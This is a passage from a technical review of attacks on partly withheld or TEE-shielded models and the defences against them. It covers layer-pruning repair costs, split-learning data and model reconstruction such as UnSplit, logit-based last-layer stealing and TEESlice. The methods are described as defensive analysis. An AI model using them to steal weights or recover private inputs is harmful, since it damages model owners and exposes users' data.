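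In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied this difference directly. They deleted a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned them on a single GPU using answers the intact models had written. Llama-3.1-8B regained about 91% of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63% on tests where it had to write out a solution, such as maths and programming. The damage extended to skills as basic as multiplication. One pruned model set up a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

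When the researchers retrained every remaining weight on maths problems similar to those in the test, the models' scores only partly recovered. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Mistral, another open model, reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

More training might have closed the gap, and one public model offers some evidence of how much might be needed. It was made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, it had regained only 49% of the original's maths score. That is a lot of training for a repair, though a small share of the trillions of tokens used to pretrain such models. The model's developers got better results after several further stages of training, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that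 full recovery is impossible.

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. All four almost completely lost the ability to solve maths problems and to call external software correctly (function calling), which AI agents need. Refusal held up better. After losing two of its 16 layers, Llama-3.2-1B kept 7% of its maths score and none of its function-calling score, but 75% of its score for refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones. The 75% overstates how much survived, because random behaviour would earn half marks on the refusal test. Corrected for this, the model kept 39% of its refusal score.

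After retraining on about a million tokens, the Llama model regained 83% of its original performance, averaged over six abilities. A laptop can handle that much training, and most of the Llama runs used one. The training data closely matched the tests, and the intact model had written the answers, so an adversary with less suitable data would probably do worse. Dhoka and colleagues also used 21 small pilot runs to plan the mixture of training data. An even mixture did as well or better when it was trained on as many extra tokens as the pilots had used, so an adversary doesn't need a sophisticated plan.

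### Clone attacks on partly shared models

Repair can take much less retraining when the missing layers come from a fine-tuned copy of a public model. *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging* (Wu, Hao and Lim, ICML 2026) describes such a case. Several parties each fine-tune the same public model for their own task, then average their weights to get a model that can do all the tasks. To protect their work, they share only the lower layers and keep the upper ones private.

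The attacker in the study is one of the participants. They freeze the layers they know, attach a replacement for the victim's private layers, and train it to match the outputs of the victim's full model, using about 100 queries by default. Wu and colleagues varied whether the attacker had the victim's shared layers, knew the structure of the private ones, and had some of the victim's data. An attacker who knew the structure also started the replacement from the public model's weights.

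In the default setup, three-quarters of the layers were shared. On a texture-recognition task with the smallest of the three image models, an attacker who knew none of the three things got 2.4% of images right, close to guessing. An attacker with only the victim's shared layers got 37.3%. One who also knew the private layers' structure, and therefore had the public starting weights, got 85.2%, well above the legitimately merged model's 52.8%. With the same knowledge, an attacker got 97.9% on the largest model.

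Adding some of the victim's data lowered accuracy on the smallest model from 85.2% to 62.9%, so more information did not always help the attacker. A sensible attacker would leave that data out, so a defender should plan for the most effective of these attacks. Accuracy generally rose with the number of shared layers.

These models are easy targets in one respect, because fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly and the public weights are therefore already close to the missing ones. A model trained from scratch, with no related public model, would not offer this shortcut. But many private models are built from public ones, and for those the cost of the original pretraining is almost no guide to the cost of repair.

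### When 90% is enough

Suppose a developer spends $200 million training a model and holds back some layers, and a thief steals the rest. If the hardness of full recovery is 0.4, the repair costs $80 million, which few criminal groups could pay. If the thief could bring an open model to the same ability for $50 million, the stolen layers would not be worth repairing. At a hardness of 0.01, the repair costs $2 million, which is $48 million less than improving the open model.

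A thief who accepts 90% recovery could spend much less. If the original training reached that level halfway through, after $100 million, and hardness at that level is 0.1, the repair costs $10 million instead of $80 million. A hardness of 0.1 is plausible, since Martic and colleagues measured 0.02 to 0.15 for ResNet50 at the 90% level, compared with about 0.35 for full recovery.

The cheaper model would be good enough for many purposes. If the original answered 80% of technical questions about a weapon correctly, a copy with 90% of its accuracy would answer 72% correctly. The thief could ask each question several times and check the answers elsewhere. They could also spend the whole retraining budget on the one subject they wanted.

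However, a language model that has recovered 90% of the *loss* may have recovered much less of its ability. An untrained model that guesses evenly among 100,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 11.5. If training lowers the loss to 2, recovering 90% of that drop gives a loss of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 11.5 = 2.95. In perplexity, that is about 19 instead of 7, a large difference in text quality.

Small losses in reliability also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 60% of the time. If its success rate per step falls to 90% of that, or 89.1%, it will complete the task without a mistake only about 0.3% of the time. So a partial repair might be enough for someone who wants an adviser but useless to someone who wants an autonomous hacker. For each dangerous use, a developer would have to measure how hard it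 is to rebuild the missing part to the lowest level of performance that use requires.

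## Copying the hidden part by observing its outputs

An adversary who has only the leaked weights must rebuild the held-back part by retraining. But if the divided model is still in use, the held-back part exchanges results with the rest of the model each time it runs, and each exchange shows what that part does with a particular input. An adversary who records enough of these exchanges can train a replacement to imitate the held-back part, which is distillation applied to one part of a model.

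How much an observer can record depends on which parts of the model they hold. Someone who queries a complete model over the internet sees its text and sometimes the scores for each word. Someone who holds some of the layers sees far more, because the activations passed between those layers and the hidden ones can contain thousands of numbers for every token. Recording them doesn't disturb the model, so the owner of the hidden part may never notice.

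### What the server sees in split learning

Much of the research on this problem comes from split learning, which organisations use mainly to protect data. A hospital (the client) could keep its patient records and the first few layers of a model on its own computers, and pay a cloud company to run the other layers on a server. The client corresponds to Alice in the earlier example, and the server to Bob. For a private input x, the client sends the activations z = f₁(x; θ₁), where θ₁ stands for the weights of its layers, and the server sends back gradients. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version in which the client also sends the correct answer y, which the server needs to calculate the loss.

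The server never receives x or θ₁, but it does receive z and y. With a language model, the correct answer at each position is the next token, so y is the private text shifted by one place, and sending it reveals that text. Liu and colleagues therefore stress the value of a three-part split, in which the client also keeps the top layers and calculates the loss itself. The server then holds only the middle of the model and receives no text, but this requires twice as much communication.

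In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) showed that a dishonest server in split learning can recover a client's private images without having the weights of the client's layers or a way to query them. Early supporters of split learning had assumed that this lack of access prevented the server from attacking those layers, which the paper called "security through obscurity". The server ignores the agreed task and trains its own encoder, which turns public images into activations, and a decoder, which turns the activations back into images. It then sends the client false gradients that push the client's layers to behave like the encoder. Once they do, the decoder can also turn the client's activations back into private images. The attack needs public data similar to the client's. It changes the client's layers instead of copying them, so it threatens the data more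 than the model.

### UnSplit

A server can also attack while following the protocol exactly. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) assumes such a server, which has no data resembling the client's and cannot choose the client's inputs. The server's owner knows only the architecture of the client's layers, which is realistic if the owner designed the model. The owner tries to recover both the inputs and a working copy of the layers from the activations alone.

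The server starts with a copy of the client's layers that has random weights θ̃₁ and with a guessed input x̃. It then alternates between two searches:

x̃ ← the input that minimises (difference between f₁(x̃; θ̃₁) and z) + λ × (noise in x̃)

θ̃₁ ← the weights that minimise (difference between f₁(x̃; θ̃₁) and z)

In the first search the server keeps the weights fixed and improves the input, and in the second it keeps the input fixed and improves the weights. The difference is a mean squared error. The noise term measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels change, and λ sets its importance, so the search favours natural-looking images. When Erdoğan and colleagues changed the input and the weights in the same update, the search often went badly.

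A match between activations does not guarantee the right answer. If the client's layer only multiplied its input by a single weight, an activation of 6 could come from a weight of 3 and an input of 2, or from a weight of 2 and an input of 3. The problem gets harder with every layer the client keeps, as the clone's accuracy on new images shows:

| Layers kept by the client | Handwritten digits (original: 98%) | Items of clothing (original: 88%) | Small photographs (original: 71%) |
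|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 95.7% | 84.3% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 66.2% | 43.7% |
| 5 | 65.3% | 11.5% | 46.8% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

Each dataset has ten categories, so guessing would score about 10%. With up to three layers on the client's side, the clone was nearly as accurate as the original on digits and clothing. With five or six, it did little better than guessing on clothing. Recovering one input took between one and five minutes on a personal computer. These were small image networks, and the same search would be far harder for transformer layers with hundreds of millions of weights each. Erdoğan and colleagues also warn that keeping more layers on the client's side makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee protection.

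The attack still worked against a published defence that trains the client's layers to make their activations less statistically dependent on the inputs. The recovered images were somewhat worse but still recognisable. The clone was as accurate as the client's own model (98.5% on digits, compared with 97.4% for the client), so a defence meant to hide data may do nothing to protect the model.

Withholding only the *last* layer from the server failed completely. The client holds the correct answers and the output layer, and sends gradients to the server. The server builds an output layer with random weights, works out the gradient that each possible answer would produce, and picks the answer whose gradient is closest to the one it received. This method identified every answer correctly, and the server could then use the answers to train its own output layer to perform as well as the client's.

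### Leaked data and leaked function

Research on split learning mostly treats model theft as a way to get at the data. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) lists "functionality stealing" as a kind of data reconstruction, because the thief can use the copied layers to turn activations back into inputs. For a developer who wants a leak to be safe, model theft matters more than data theft, because a server with a working copy of the client's layers can run the model alone, even if it has never seen a single record. Reading a patient's record harms the patient but doesn't let the server run the model without the client.

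An attacker who recovers an input can pair it with the activations it produced and use the pair to train a copy of the hidden layers. A better copy makes the next input easier to recover, and UnSplit exploits both effects.

The latest results on language models are mainly about recovering data. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) studied a model split into three parts, where a provider hosts the middle layers and a customer privately fine-tunes the top and bottom ones. The provider still has the original versions of all three parts. It can run the middle layers' output through the original top layers to get a first guess at the response, then refine its guesses for both the prompt and the response. Across three models and three datasets, the attack scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on a combined measure of how well it recovered the two. The provider learned what the customer had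 written, but it already had nearly the same model as the customer.

Keeping more layers private also helps protect data, but not enough. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a server recovered about 44% of the input tokens when the user kept the bottom four layers private and about 35% when the user kept eight. The paper treats such figures as lower bounds, since an attacker who also used the context of each word could recover more. Even the last activations reveal the input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) advises anyone who stores or transmits them to consider them as sensitive as the text itself.

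### Hiding the bottom layers instead of the top

Huang and colleagues directly studied how attackers can copy the function of hidden layers when a vendor installs a language model on a customer's machine and locks a few of its layers in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Earlier designs locked the top layers. Huang and colleagues propose a design called SOLID that locks the bottom layers instead, and they compared the two approaches by attacking both.

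Their attacker fills the gap with random weights and trains in one of three ways:

- *FT-all* trains the replacement and the exposed layers together to reproduce the complete model's answers.
- *FT-closed* has the same target but keeps the exposed layers fixed.
- *SEM* ignores the exposed layers and trains the replacement to reproduce the activations that leave the secured part.

They measured success with a *distillation ratio*:

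R(I) = expected score of the copy when the layers in set I are hidden ÷ expected score of the original

If the original scores 80 on a test and the copy 60, the ratio is 75%. A low ratio means good protection. The researchers averaged the ratio over 16 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge, programming, maths and general ability. For comparison, they also attacked a fully hidden model, for which the attacker knows the architecture but must train every layer from random weights. The table gives the averages for FT-all.

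| Model | Last layer hidden | Bottom layers hidden (SOLID) | Whole model hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

The other two attacks gave almost the same results on Llama2-70B, with 77% to 78% for the last layer and 22% to 23% for SOLID.

SOLID hid the bottom two layers of Llama2-70B, which make up 2.5% of the parameters according to the paper's table and 1.25% according to its text. The table is probably right, because two of the model's 80 layers make up 2.5%. The comparison with the top of Llama2-70B in the table above is slightly unequal, since that design hid only one layer. But for the two models with seven billion weights, both designs hid a single layer and the gap was just as wide, so the extra layer can't explain it. Huang and colleagues also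 compared hiding the bottom two layers of Llama2-70B with hiding the top two, and the bottom two again gave much better protection.

This is likely because an attacker who lacks only the last layer has the correct activations up to that point and just needs to turn them into words. Without the first layer, every later layer receives the wrong inputs, as in the game-playing network whose first layer Martic and colleagues found hard to replace.

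More data helped attackers copy a hidden top layer but hardly helped them copy the bottom. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of examples from 51,000 to 500,000 on Llama2-7B, the ratio for the last layer rose from 86.5% to 96.9%, almost a complete copy, while the ratio for SOLID rose only from 25.3% to 25.8%.

Customers could still fine-tune models protected by SOLID effectively. After fine-tuning for six fields, including law, medicine and finance, these models performed within 4% of models without hidden layers. But hiding more layers reduced performance. Llama2-7B's accuracy after fine-tuning for maths fell from 29% with one hidden layer to 21% with five.

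### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the bottom layers protect a model better. It concerns a transformer with L layers in which the layer at position αL is hidden, so α = 0.1 would be a tenth of the way up. The output is a table of numbers with one row for each token. According to the theorem, there is a transition point α* between 0 and 1 such that:

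1. If the hidden layer lies below α*, the copy's output almost surely has rank one for every input.
2. If it lies above α*, there is at least one possible model whose copy gives an output of higher rank for some input, whatever weights the attacker finds for the missing layer.

Rank one means that every row is a multiple of the same row, as with (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The tokens then all point in the same direction, and the model has lost nearly everything that distinguished them. The second statement is much weaker than the first, because it means only that collapse is not inevitable above α*, not that the attacker will succeed.

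The proof relies on attention's tendency to make tokens more alike. In the simplified model, each layer adds to every token a weighted average of all the tokens. Whatever the tokens have in common doubles at each layer, while their differences grow by a smaller factor, 1 + β, where β is less than 1. If β were 0.8, the differences relative to the common part would shrink to 0.9 of their previous size at each layer, and to about 0.0002 of their original size after 80 layers. The differences shrink most when the hidden layer is near the bottom, because more layers come after it.

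The assumptions are a long way from a real model:

- The number of layers is infinite.
- Each layer consists of attention alone, without the feed-forward blocks that hold most of a transformer's weights.
- Only one layer is hidden, and the attacker has every other layer exactly right.
- The attention weights have a fixed upper bound on their size.
- The attacker's replacement comes from a continuous random distribution, so it has no chance of matching the original perfectly.

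Even a microscopic error in the replacement can ruin the outputs if there are infinitely many layers above it. But in a model with 80 layers, a replacement that is almost right gives outputs that are almost right, and the theorem gives no bound on how close an attacker can get. The proof also has a gap, because one step uses the claim that the common part of the tokens always exactly doubles. This is generally true only if each token receives as much attention in total as it gives out, which is not the case in trained models.

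The experiments support some kind of transition, but not the same one in every model. In Llama2-7B, hiding any single layer below about the fourteenth kept the ratio near 20%, and the protection weakened above that. In Phi-2, only hiding the first pair of layers gave good protection. In OPT-350M, a much smaller model, hiding layers in the middle worked best. A vendor would have to test each model, since the theorem doesn't give the value of α*.

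### How strong was the attacker?

The claim that SOLID is as secure as hiding the whole model depends on what a ratio of 22% means. Nearly all of that 22% comes from guessing. On Llama2-70B, eight multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests account for more than 99% of SOLID's total. On tests of programming, maths and factual recall, where a model must produce the answer itself, the copy's ratio was at or near zero. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, offers two options per question. If the original got 80% right, random guessing would give a ratio of 62.5%. The copy's ratio was 62.6% with SOLID and 63.0% with the whole model hidden.

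In one way this makes SOLID look better, because the copy had learned almost nothing. But it also makes the comparison with a fully hidden model uninformative. Nobody could train a 70-billion-weight language model from random weights on 51,000 examples, so hiding the whole model was bound to reduce this attacker to guessing. Hiding two layers did too, but the matching scores don't show that it protects the model equally well. Two attackers who fail completely get the same score, even if one was close to succeeding and the other would have needed far more computing power.

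The attacker also started from a worse position than necessary. A layer with random weights adds noise to the activations that pass through it, and removing the layer entirely is often much less harmful. The deletion results in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* imply that the base version of Llama2-7B has at least two layers below the fourteenth that can be removed with little harm. If one of these were the hidden layer, an attacker who left it out would start with most of the model's ability, while the attacker in the SOLID experiments ended with almost none. This shortcut probably wouldn't defeat SOLID itself, because the first layer is harder to do without, but better starting weights, which a public base model can supply, might.

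SEM's failure also suggests that the training was at fault. The attacker knows the inputs to the secured layers and sees their exact outputs for every token of every query. Under those conditions, two layers are a small network to learn, even with about 1.75 billion weights. Yet SEM did no better than the attacks that used only the final answers. The examples contain much information about the hidden layers, and a different training method might extract more of it.

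SOLID makes a related assumption when choosing how many layers to hide, which is that a model's loss before an attack predicts its loss afterwards. It replaces the bottom layers with random weights, measures the loss without any training, and calls the result the *distillation difficulty*. It then hides the smallest number of bottom layers whose score is within 5% of the score for a fully hidden model. Huang and colleagues justify this by arguing that the attack moves the weights of a large network only slightly. The prediction was good on Llama2-7B, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.98. However, an attacker who trains for long enough to rebuild the layers moves the weights a long way, so the loss before training is a poor predictor of the loss after that attack.

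Testing a copy immediately after distillation can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied showing users a model's final answer but not its reasoning. Some defences seemed to work at first, then failed once the attacker trained the copy further with reinforcement learning. This result may not apply to hidden layers, which are a different target from hidden reasoning, and a copy that scores zero on maths gives reinforcement learning little to build on. But Huang and colleagues tested their copies only straight after distillation, so they did not rule out this attack.

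Three attacks failed to copy a model whose bottom layers were hidden, and ten times as much data made almost no difference. The same methods nearly copied a model whose last layer was hidden. A vendor can still conclude from these results that the bottom is a better place to hide layers than the top, and that an attacker who uses simple methods, a random starting point and half a million examples will probably fail. But hiding the bottom layers is as safe as hiding the whole model only against that kind of attacker.

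### Calculating the last layer from output scores

The top of a model is vulnerable in another way, because an attacker may be able to work out the last layer's weights by algebra, without training anything. Carlini and colleagues published this attack on commercial language models in 2024, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains why it works.

A language model finishes by multiplying its last activations, a list of h numbers, by a large grid of weights W to get one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the scores cannot all vary independently. For example, a model might have 32,000 possible tokens but a list of only 4,096 activations.

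A small example shows how outputs can reveal the weights. Suppose h is 1, the vocabulary has three tokens and W is (1, 2, 3). An activation of 2 produces the scores (2, 4, 6), and an activation of 5 produces (5, 10, 15). Every response lies on the same line, whose direction reveals W up to a scaling factor. The attacker can't tell whether W is (1, 2, 3) with an activation of 2 or (2, 4, 6) with an activation of 1, but the two versions behave identically.

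In a full-sized model, the attacker collects the scores for many prompts and counts how many responses it takes before each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker finds this number, h, with a singular value decomposition, which also recovers W up to a change of coordinates. Because models rescale their activations to a fixed length just before the last step, the attacker can narrow the unknown change of coordinates to a rotation. No query can reveal the rotation, because it doesn't affect any output.

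One defence is to add noise to the scores. In Khilar's toy model, with h = 64, the attack still found h when the noise was about as large as the scores, though the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes disturbing the scores in a way designed to hide h while leaving the model usable.

Hiding the scores from users, as many providers do, is not a complete defence either. Some services let a user add a bias to chosen tokens, which makes the model more or less likely to pick them. Earlier researchers could recover the differences between scores by varying the bias and seeing which token the model picked. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) recovers the original scores from the tokens alone, by exploiting how computers round numbers when they add the bias. The method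 worked on 11 public models from seven families.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a model's output probabilities determine its final activations, the inputs to its last layer, up to a linear transformation. A service that returns full probabilities therefore gives its users much the same information as someone holding the layers next to the hidden part would have in a split model.

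An adversary who holds every layer except W has an even easier task than an outside customer, because they can calculate the activations and so know both the input and the output of the missing step. In the tiny case, they would know the activation was 2 and the scores were (2, 4, 6), so they could work out that W is exactly (1, 2, 3). Withholding only W therefore gives almost no protection if the adversary can see the scores.

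The algebra works for only one layer, W. Below W, the network contains non-linear steps, and many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. In one toy example, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a grid without affecting any output, because the inputs used only 8 of the 64 available dimensions. An outsider can't recover those 1,792 weights from queries. But a thief who wants a working copy doesn't need them, because distillation tries to reproduce the function, and any set of weights that computes it is enough.

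### How many queries are too many?

A developer could try to stop all of these attacks by limiting the number of queries. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) examines how far this can work. It aims for a model that anyone can download and run but that gives good answers only when its owner has authorized that particular input. A later set of slides, *OML* (Cheng, 2025), describes this as dividing the model into a very small amount of "critical compute", which the owner keeps, and a large remainder, which the owner publishes.

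Cheng and colleagues define security as a game. The adversary receives the entire published part and the answers to N authorised queries, and must produce a model that runs without permission. The adversary wins if this model's answer to a fresh input is close enough to the original's. A scheme is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power has a good chance of winning.

Their first result is that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. The answers alone contain enough information to reconstruct the function, however well the owner hides the secret part. In the extreme case, an adversary could submit every possible input and record the answers.

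A second theorem puts a number on "enough". An adversary who finds the best fit to the answers will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an average squared error of at most ε if:

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

Here C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and d measures how many different patterns the possible models could fit. Roughly speaking, d rises with the number of unknown weights. If d is one million and ε is 0.1, the adversary needs about 100 million times C queries. Halving the error to 0.05 takes four times as many. To prevent copies of a given quality, the owner has to keep N below a cap of this form.

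Staying below the cap doesn't guarantee safety. The theorem gives a number of queries that is sufficient for a copy, but a cleverer adversary may need fewer. It assumes randomly chosen inputs, whereas a real attacker can choose the most revealing ones. Copying may also be harder than the theorem implies, because the theorem assumes that the adversary can find the best fit. For a neural network, that may take an impractical amount of computation. Huang and colleagues' attacker had half a million examples and still couldn't find a good replacement for one layer, so training can be the obstacle even when an adversary has plenty of data.

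The formula also implies that the smaller the held-back part of a divided model, the fewer answers an adversary needs to reconstruct it. An adversary who already has the remainder is uncertain only about the held-back part, so the relevant d should shrink with the size of that part. But the owner wants to hold back as little as possible, because secure hardware and extra communication are expensive.

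A cap on queries could also interfere with ordinary use. A hospital that sends its locally installed model 10,000 queries a day would reach 500,000, the size of the largest attack on SOLID, in 50 days. The vendor could not easily tell a busy hospital from an attacker slowly copying the hidden part. A cap low enough to stop the attacker might also stop the hospital, unless each answer from the hidden part reveals much less than a full set of activations.

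## Keeping selected layers in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can reduce what each answer reveals, because the vendor can encrypt the activations that leave it and show the customer only the model's final decision. The simplest design would run the whole model inside the TEE, but this would usually be slow. Most TEEs are part of a computer's main processor, which multiplies large grids of numbers far more slowly than the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) also cites the limited protected memory and the time it takes to move data in and out of it.

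*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) cites an earlier measurement in which a model ran up to about 50 times slower inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Zhang, Gong and colleagues ran their own tests for the paper on a desktop computer, and models ran 37 to 76 times slower. VGG16, a network that classifies images, processed 103 images a second on the GPU and fewer than two in the TEE. These figures are for older hardware, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tests newer TEEs that can hold a language model with seven billion weights. But in June 2024 a GPU with a built-in TEE cost about $30,000, more than 15 times as much as a good consumer GPU without one.

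Designers therefore looked for a small part of the model to protect. Ordinary software already does this. A banking app, for example, can keep its secret keys in the TEE and run everything else outside. The approach works for a model only if protecting a small part of it is enough, as it is with the app's keys.

### Five choices of what to shield

Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five groups and rebuilt one from each.

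DarkneTZ shields the deep layers, those nearest the output, because in its experiments they revealed the most about which examples were in the training data. Serdab shields the shallow layers, whose activations are the easiest to turn back into the original input. Magnitude shields the weights with the largest absolute values, because changing just a few of them badly damages a model. SOTER shields layers chosen at random from the middle and multiplies the exposed ones by a secret number to hide their true values.

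ShadowNet keeps only the non-linear steps in secure hardware, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU has no weights, so ShadowNet sends the learned weights of every convolution layer (the layers that do most of the computation in an image network) to the GPU. Its security depends entirely on disguising those weights first, by adding random numbers and shuffling their order.

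The five schemes did not all have the same purpose. Serdab was designed to hide a user's data from an untrusted server, so poor protection of the model would not be surprising. DarkneTZ and Magnitude were tested against thieves, but those thieves did not start from a public model.

### Filling the gaps from a public model

The attacker in *No Privacy Left Outside* owns the device and can read everything outside the TEE. The attack has three steps:

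1. Work out the model's architecture and download a public base model with the same or an equivalent one.
2. Copy the exposed weights into the public model, so that only the shielded parts still have their public values.
3. Send the protected model some images, record its answers, and train the copy on them.

The attacker made less than one query for every 100 training images, which is fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images. The attacker also saw only the top category for each image, without any scores. This is realistic for phone apps, since all 24 of the Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked showed users only the top category.

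They ran the attack on three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), each trained on four datasets. The table also includes their own design, TEESlice. The third column is the plain average of the twelve published results. The last column is the published average of the copy's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a copy made when the TEE held the whole model.

| Held in the TEE | Design | Average accuracy of the copy | Relative to full shielding |
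|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | – | 24% | 1.00 |
| Private slices and non-linear layers | TEESlice | 29% | 1.23 |
| Random 20% of layers | SOTER | 73% | 3.76 |
| Largest 1% of weights, and ReLU layers | Magnitude | 76% | 3.91 |
| Last layer | DarkneTZ | 78% | 3.92 |
| First four layers | Serdab | 79% | 4.03 |
| Non-linear layers, with the rest disguised | ShadowNet | 78% | 4.28 |
| Nothing | – | 84% | 4.28 |

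Even SOTER, the best of the five older schemes, closed less than a fifth of the gap between no protection and full protection. Against ShadowNet, the attacker used the public model to undo the disguise and recovered 95% of the hidden weights. The twelve results for ShadowNet average 3.98, not the published 4.28, but that is still close to no protection. A second attack, which guesses whether an image was in the training data, also did better against all five schemes than against a fully shielded model, where it did no better than chance.

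The attacker started from the public model in every case, including when the TEE held the whole model. The jump from 24% to more than 70% therefore comes from the exposed weights.

These results complicate Huang and colleagues' case for hiding a model's bottom layers, because their attacker replaced the hidden layers with random weights. When the attacker used layers from a public model instead, shielding the first four layers worked slightly worse than shielding only the last one. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's copy of ResNet18 classified 93.9% of images correctly when the first four layers were hidden, compared with 95.9% for the unprotected model. Hiding the first layers of an image network probably helps so little because they detect simple features such as edges, which are useful for almost any task, so fine-tuning hardly changes them.

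All of these are small image classifiers that their owners had fine-tuned from public models. They have millions of weights, while a large language model has billions. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same study, added two more image networks and reported similar averages: 3.85 to 4.56 for the older schemes, 4.57 for no protection and 1.32 for the TEESlice scheme. Neither version tried the attack on the older schemes with a large language model. The attack mainly requires a public model close to the private one, which is at least as easy to find for language models as for image classifiers.

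### Shielding more of the model

Zhang and colleagues put more of the model in the TEE step by step until the copy was no better than one made from a fully shielded model. On average, they had to shield 82% of the computation when they started from the deep layers, 91% when they chose the largest weights, and 95% when they started from the shallow layers or picked layers at random. In 35 of the 48 combinations of scheme, model and dataset, they had to shield the whole model.

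The share of computation that had to be shielded also varied unpredictably. To protect AlexNet by shielding its deep layers, the TEE had to run all of the computation for two datasets but only 39% for the other two. To find a safe setting, a vendor would have to attack every new model at many settings.

### Why a later cut fails

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to the order of work. In all five schemes, the vendor first trains the private model and then decides where to cut it. They call this *training before partition*. Fine-tuning starts from the public weights and can change every layer:

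private weights of layer i = public weights of layer i + Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the change that training on the private data made to that layer's weights. Suppose the model has ten layers and the TEE holds two of them. The attacker can read the other eight, including their changes. For the two hidden layers, the attacker has the public weights and lacks only the changes, which are usually small. With a few hundred queries, the attacker can make up for much of what is missing.

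No choice of layers avoids this problem, because all of them contain the private information. Splitting the model after training can only divide that information between the TEE and the GPU.

### How TEESlice works

TEESlice reverses the order. The vendor decides which weights will be exposed before any private training takes place, and never trains those weights on private data. This is *partition before training*. The process has six steps:

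1. The vendor takes a public model, called the *backbone*, and freezes its weights. The experiments used ResNet18.
2. The vendor attaches many small extra layers, called *slices*. Each one takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds its own result into a nearby later layer. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it supplements.
3. The vendor trains the slices on the private data. Each slice's output is multiplied by a number α, which training also adjusts. The training penalises complexity as well as mistakes, so slices that contribute little end up with a small α.
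4. The vendor removes the slices with the smallest α, retrains the rest, and repeats. Removal pauses whenever accuracy falls more than 1% below that of an ordinary private model.
5. The remaining slices go into the TEE, along with the backbone's non-linear steps. The GPU gets the backbone's linear layers, which do most of the computation.
6. When the model runs, the TEE masks the activations before it sends them to the GPU.

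The last step stops the GPU's owner from copying the slices by observing what enters and leaves them. The TEE adds a random mask r to the activations h. Because the GPU computes only a linear function g, the TEE can remove the effect of the mask afterwards:

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

If the layer multiplies by 3, the activation is 5 and the mask is 4, the GPU receives 5 + 4 = 9 and returns 27. The TEE subtracts 3 × 4 = 12 and gets 15, which is 3 × 5. In practice, the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely and the GPU's owner learns nothing about the activation h. This holds only if the TEE never uses the same mask twice. The vendor can calculate g(r), the layer's output for the mask, in advance so that the TEE doesn't have to do it while the user waits.

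The owner could also send back false results to see how the TEE reacts. To catch this, the TEE multiplies the GPU's result by a random list of numbers s. If W is the layer's grid of weights, an honest result satisfies

(hᵀW)s = hᵀ(Ws)

The TEE has already stored Ws, so the check takes far less work than repeating the whole multiplication.

### What TEESlice costs

On average, TEESlice ran only 5% of the computation inside the TEE. It processed 41 to 86 images a second, about 18 times faster than a fully shielded model but 1.4 to 12 times slower than the unprotected models on the GPU. The small amount of work in the TEE still dominated the running time. The slices took 40% of it, moving data took 36%, the non-linear steps took 21% and the GPU's work took 3%.

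Accuracy fell by an average of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which improved because the backbone was a better network. Some losses were larger, such as ResNet34's drop from 81.0% to 76.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

The extra accuracy behind TEESlice's stealing figure of 1.23 probably comes from the public backbone rather than from a leak. An attacker who knew only which backbone the vendor had used got an average of 31% right, and one who also knew where the slices were and how they were built got 29%. The researchers raised the number of queries to as many as 30,000 and found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding.

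This guarantee assumes that the TEE is secure. Zhang and colleagues left out physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing or memory use. Several reviewers of the paper worried that a busy device would run out of masks. The researchers replied that the device could request a new batch from the vendor when fewer than 5% were left, so a heavily used model would need regular contact with its vendor.

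### From image classifiers to language models

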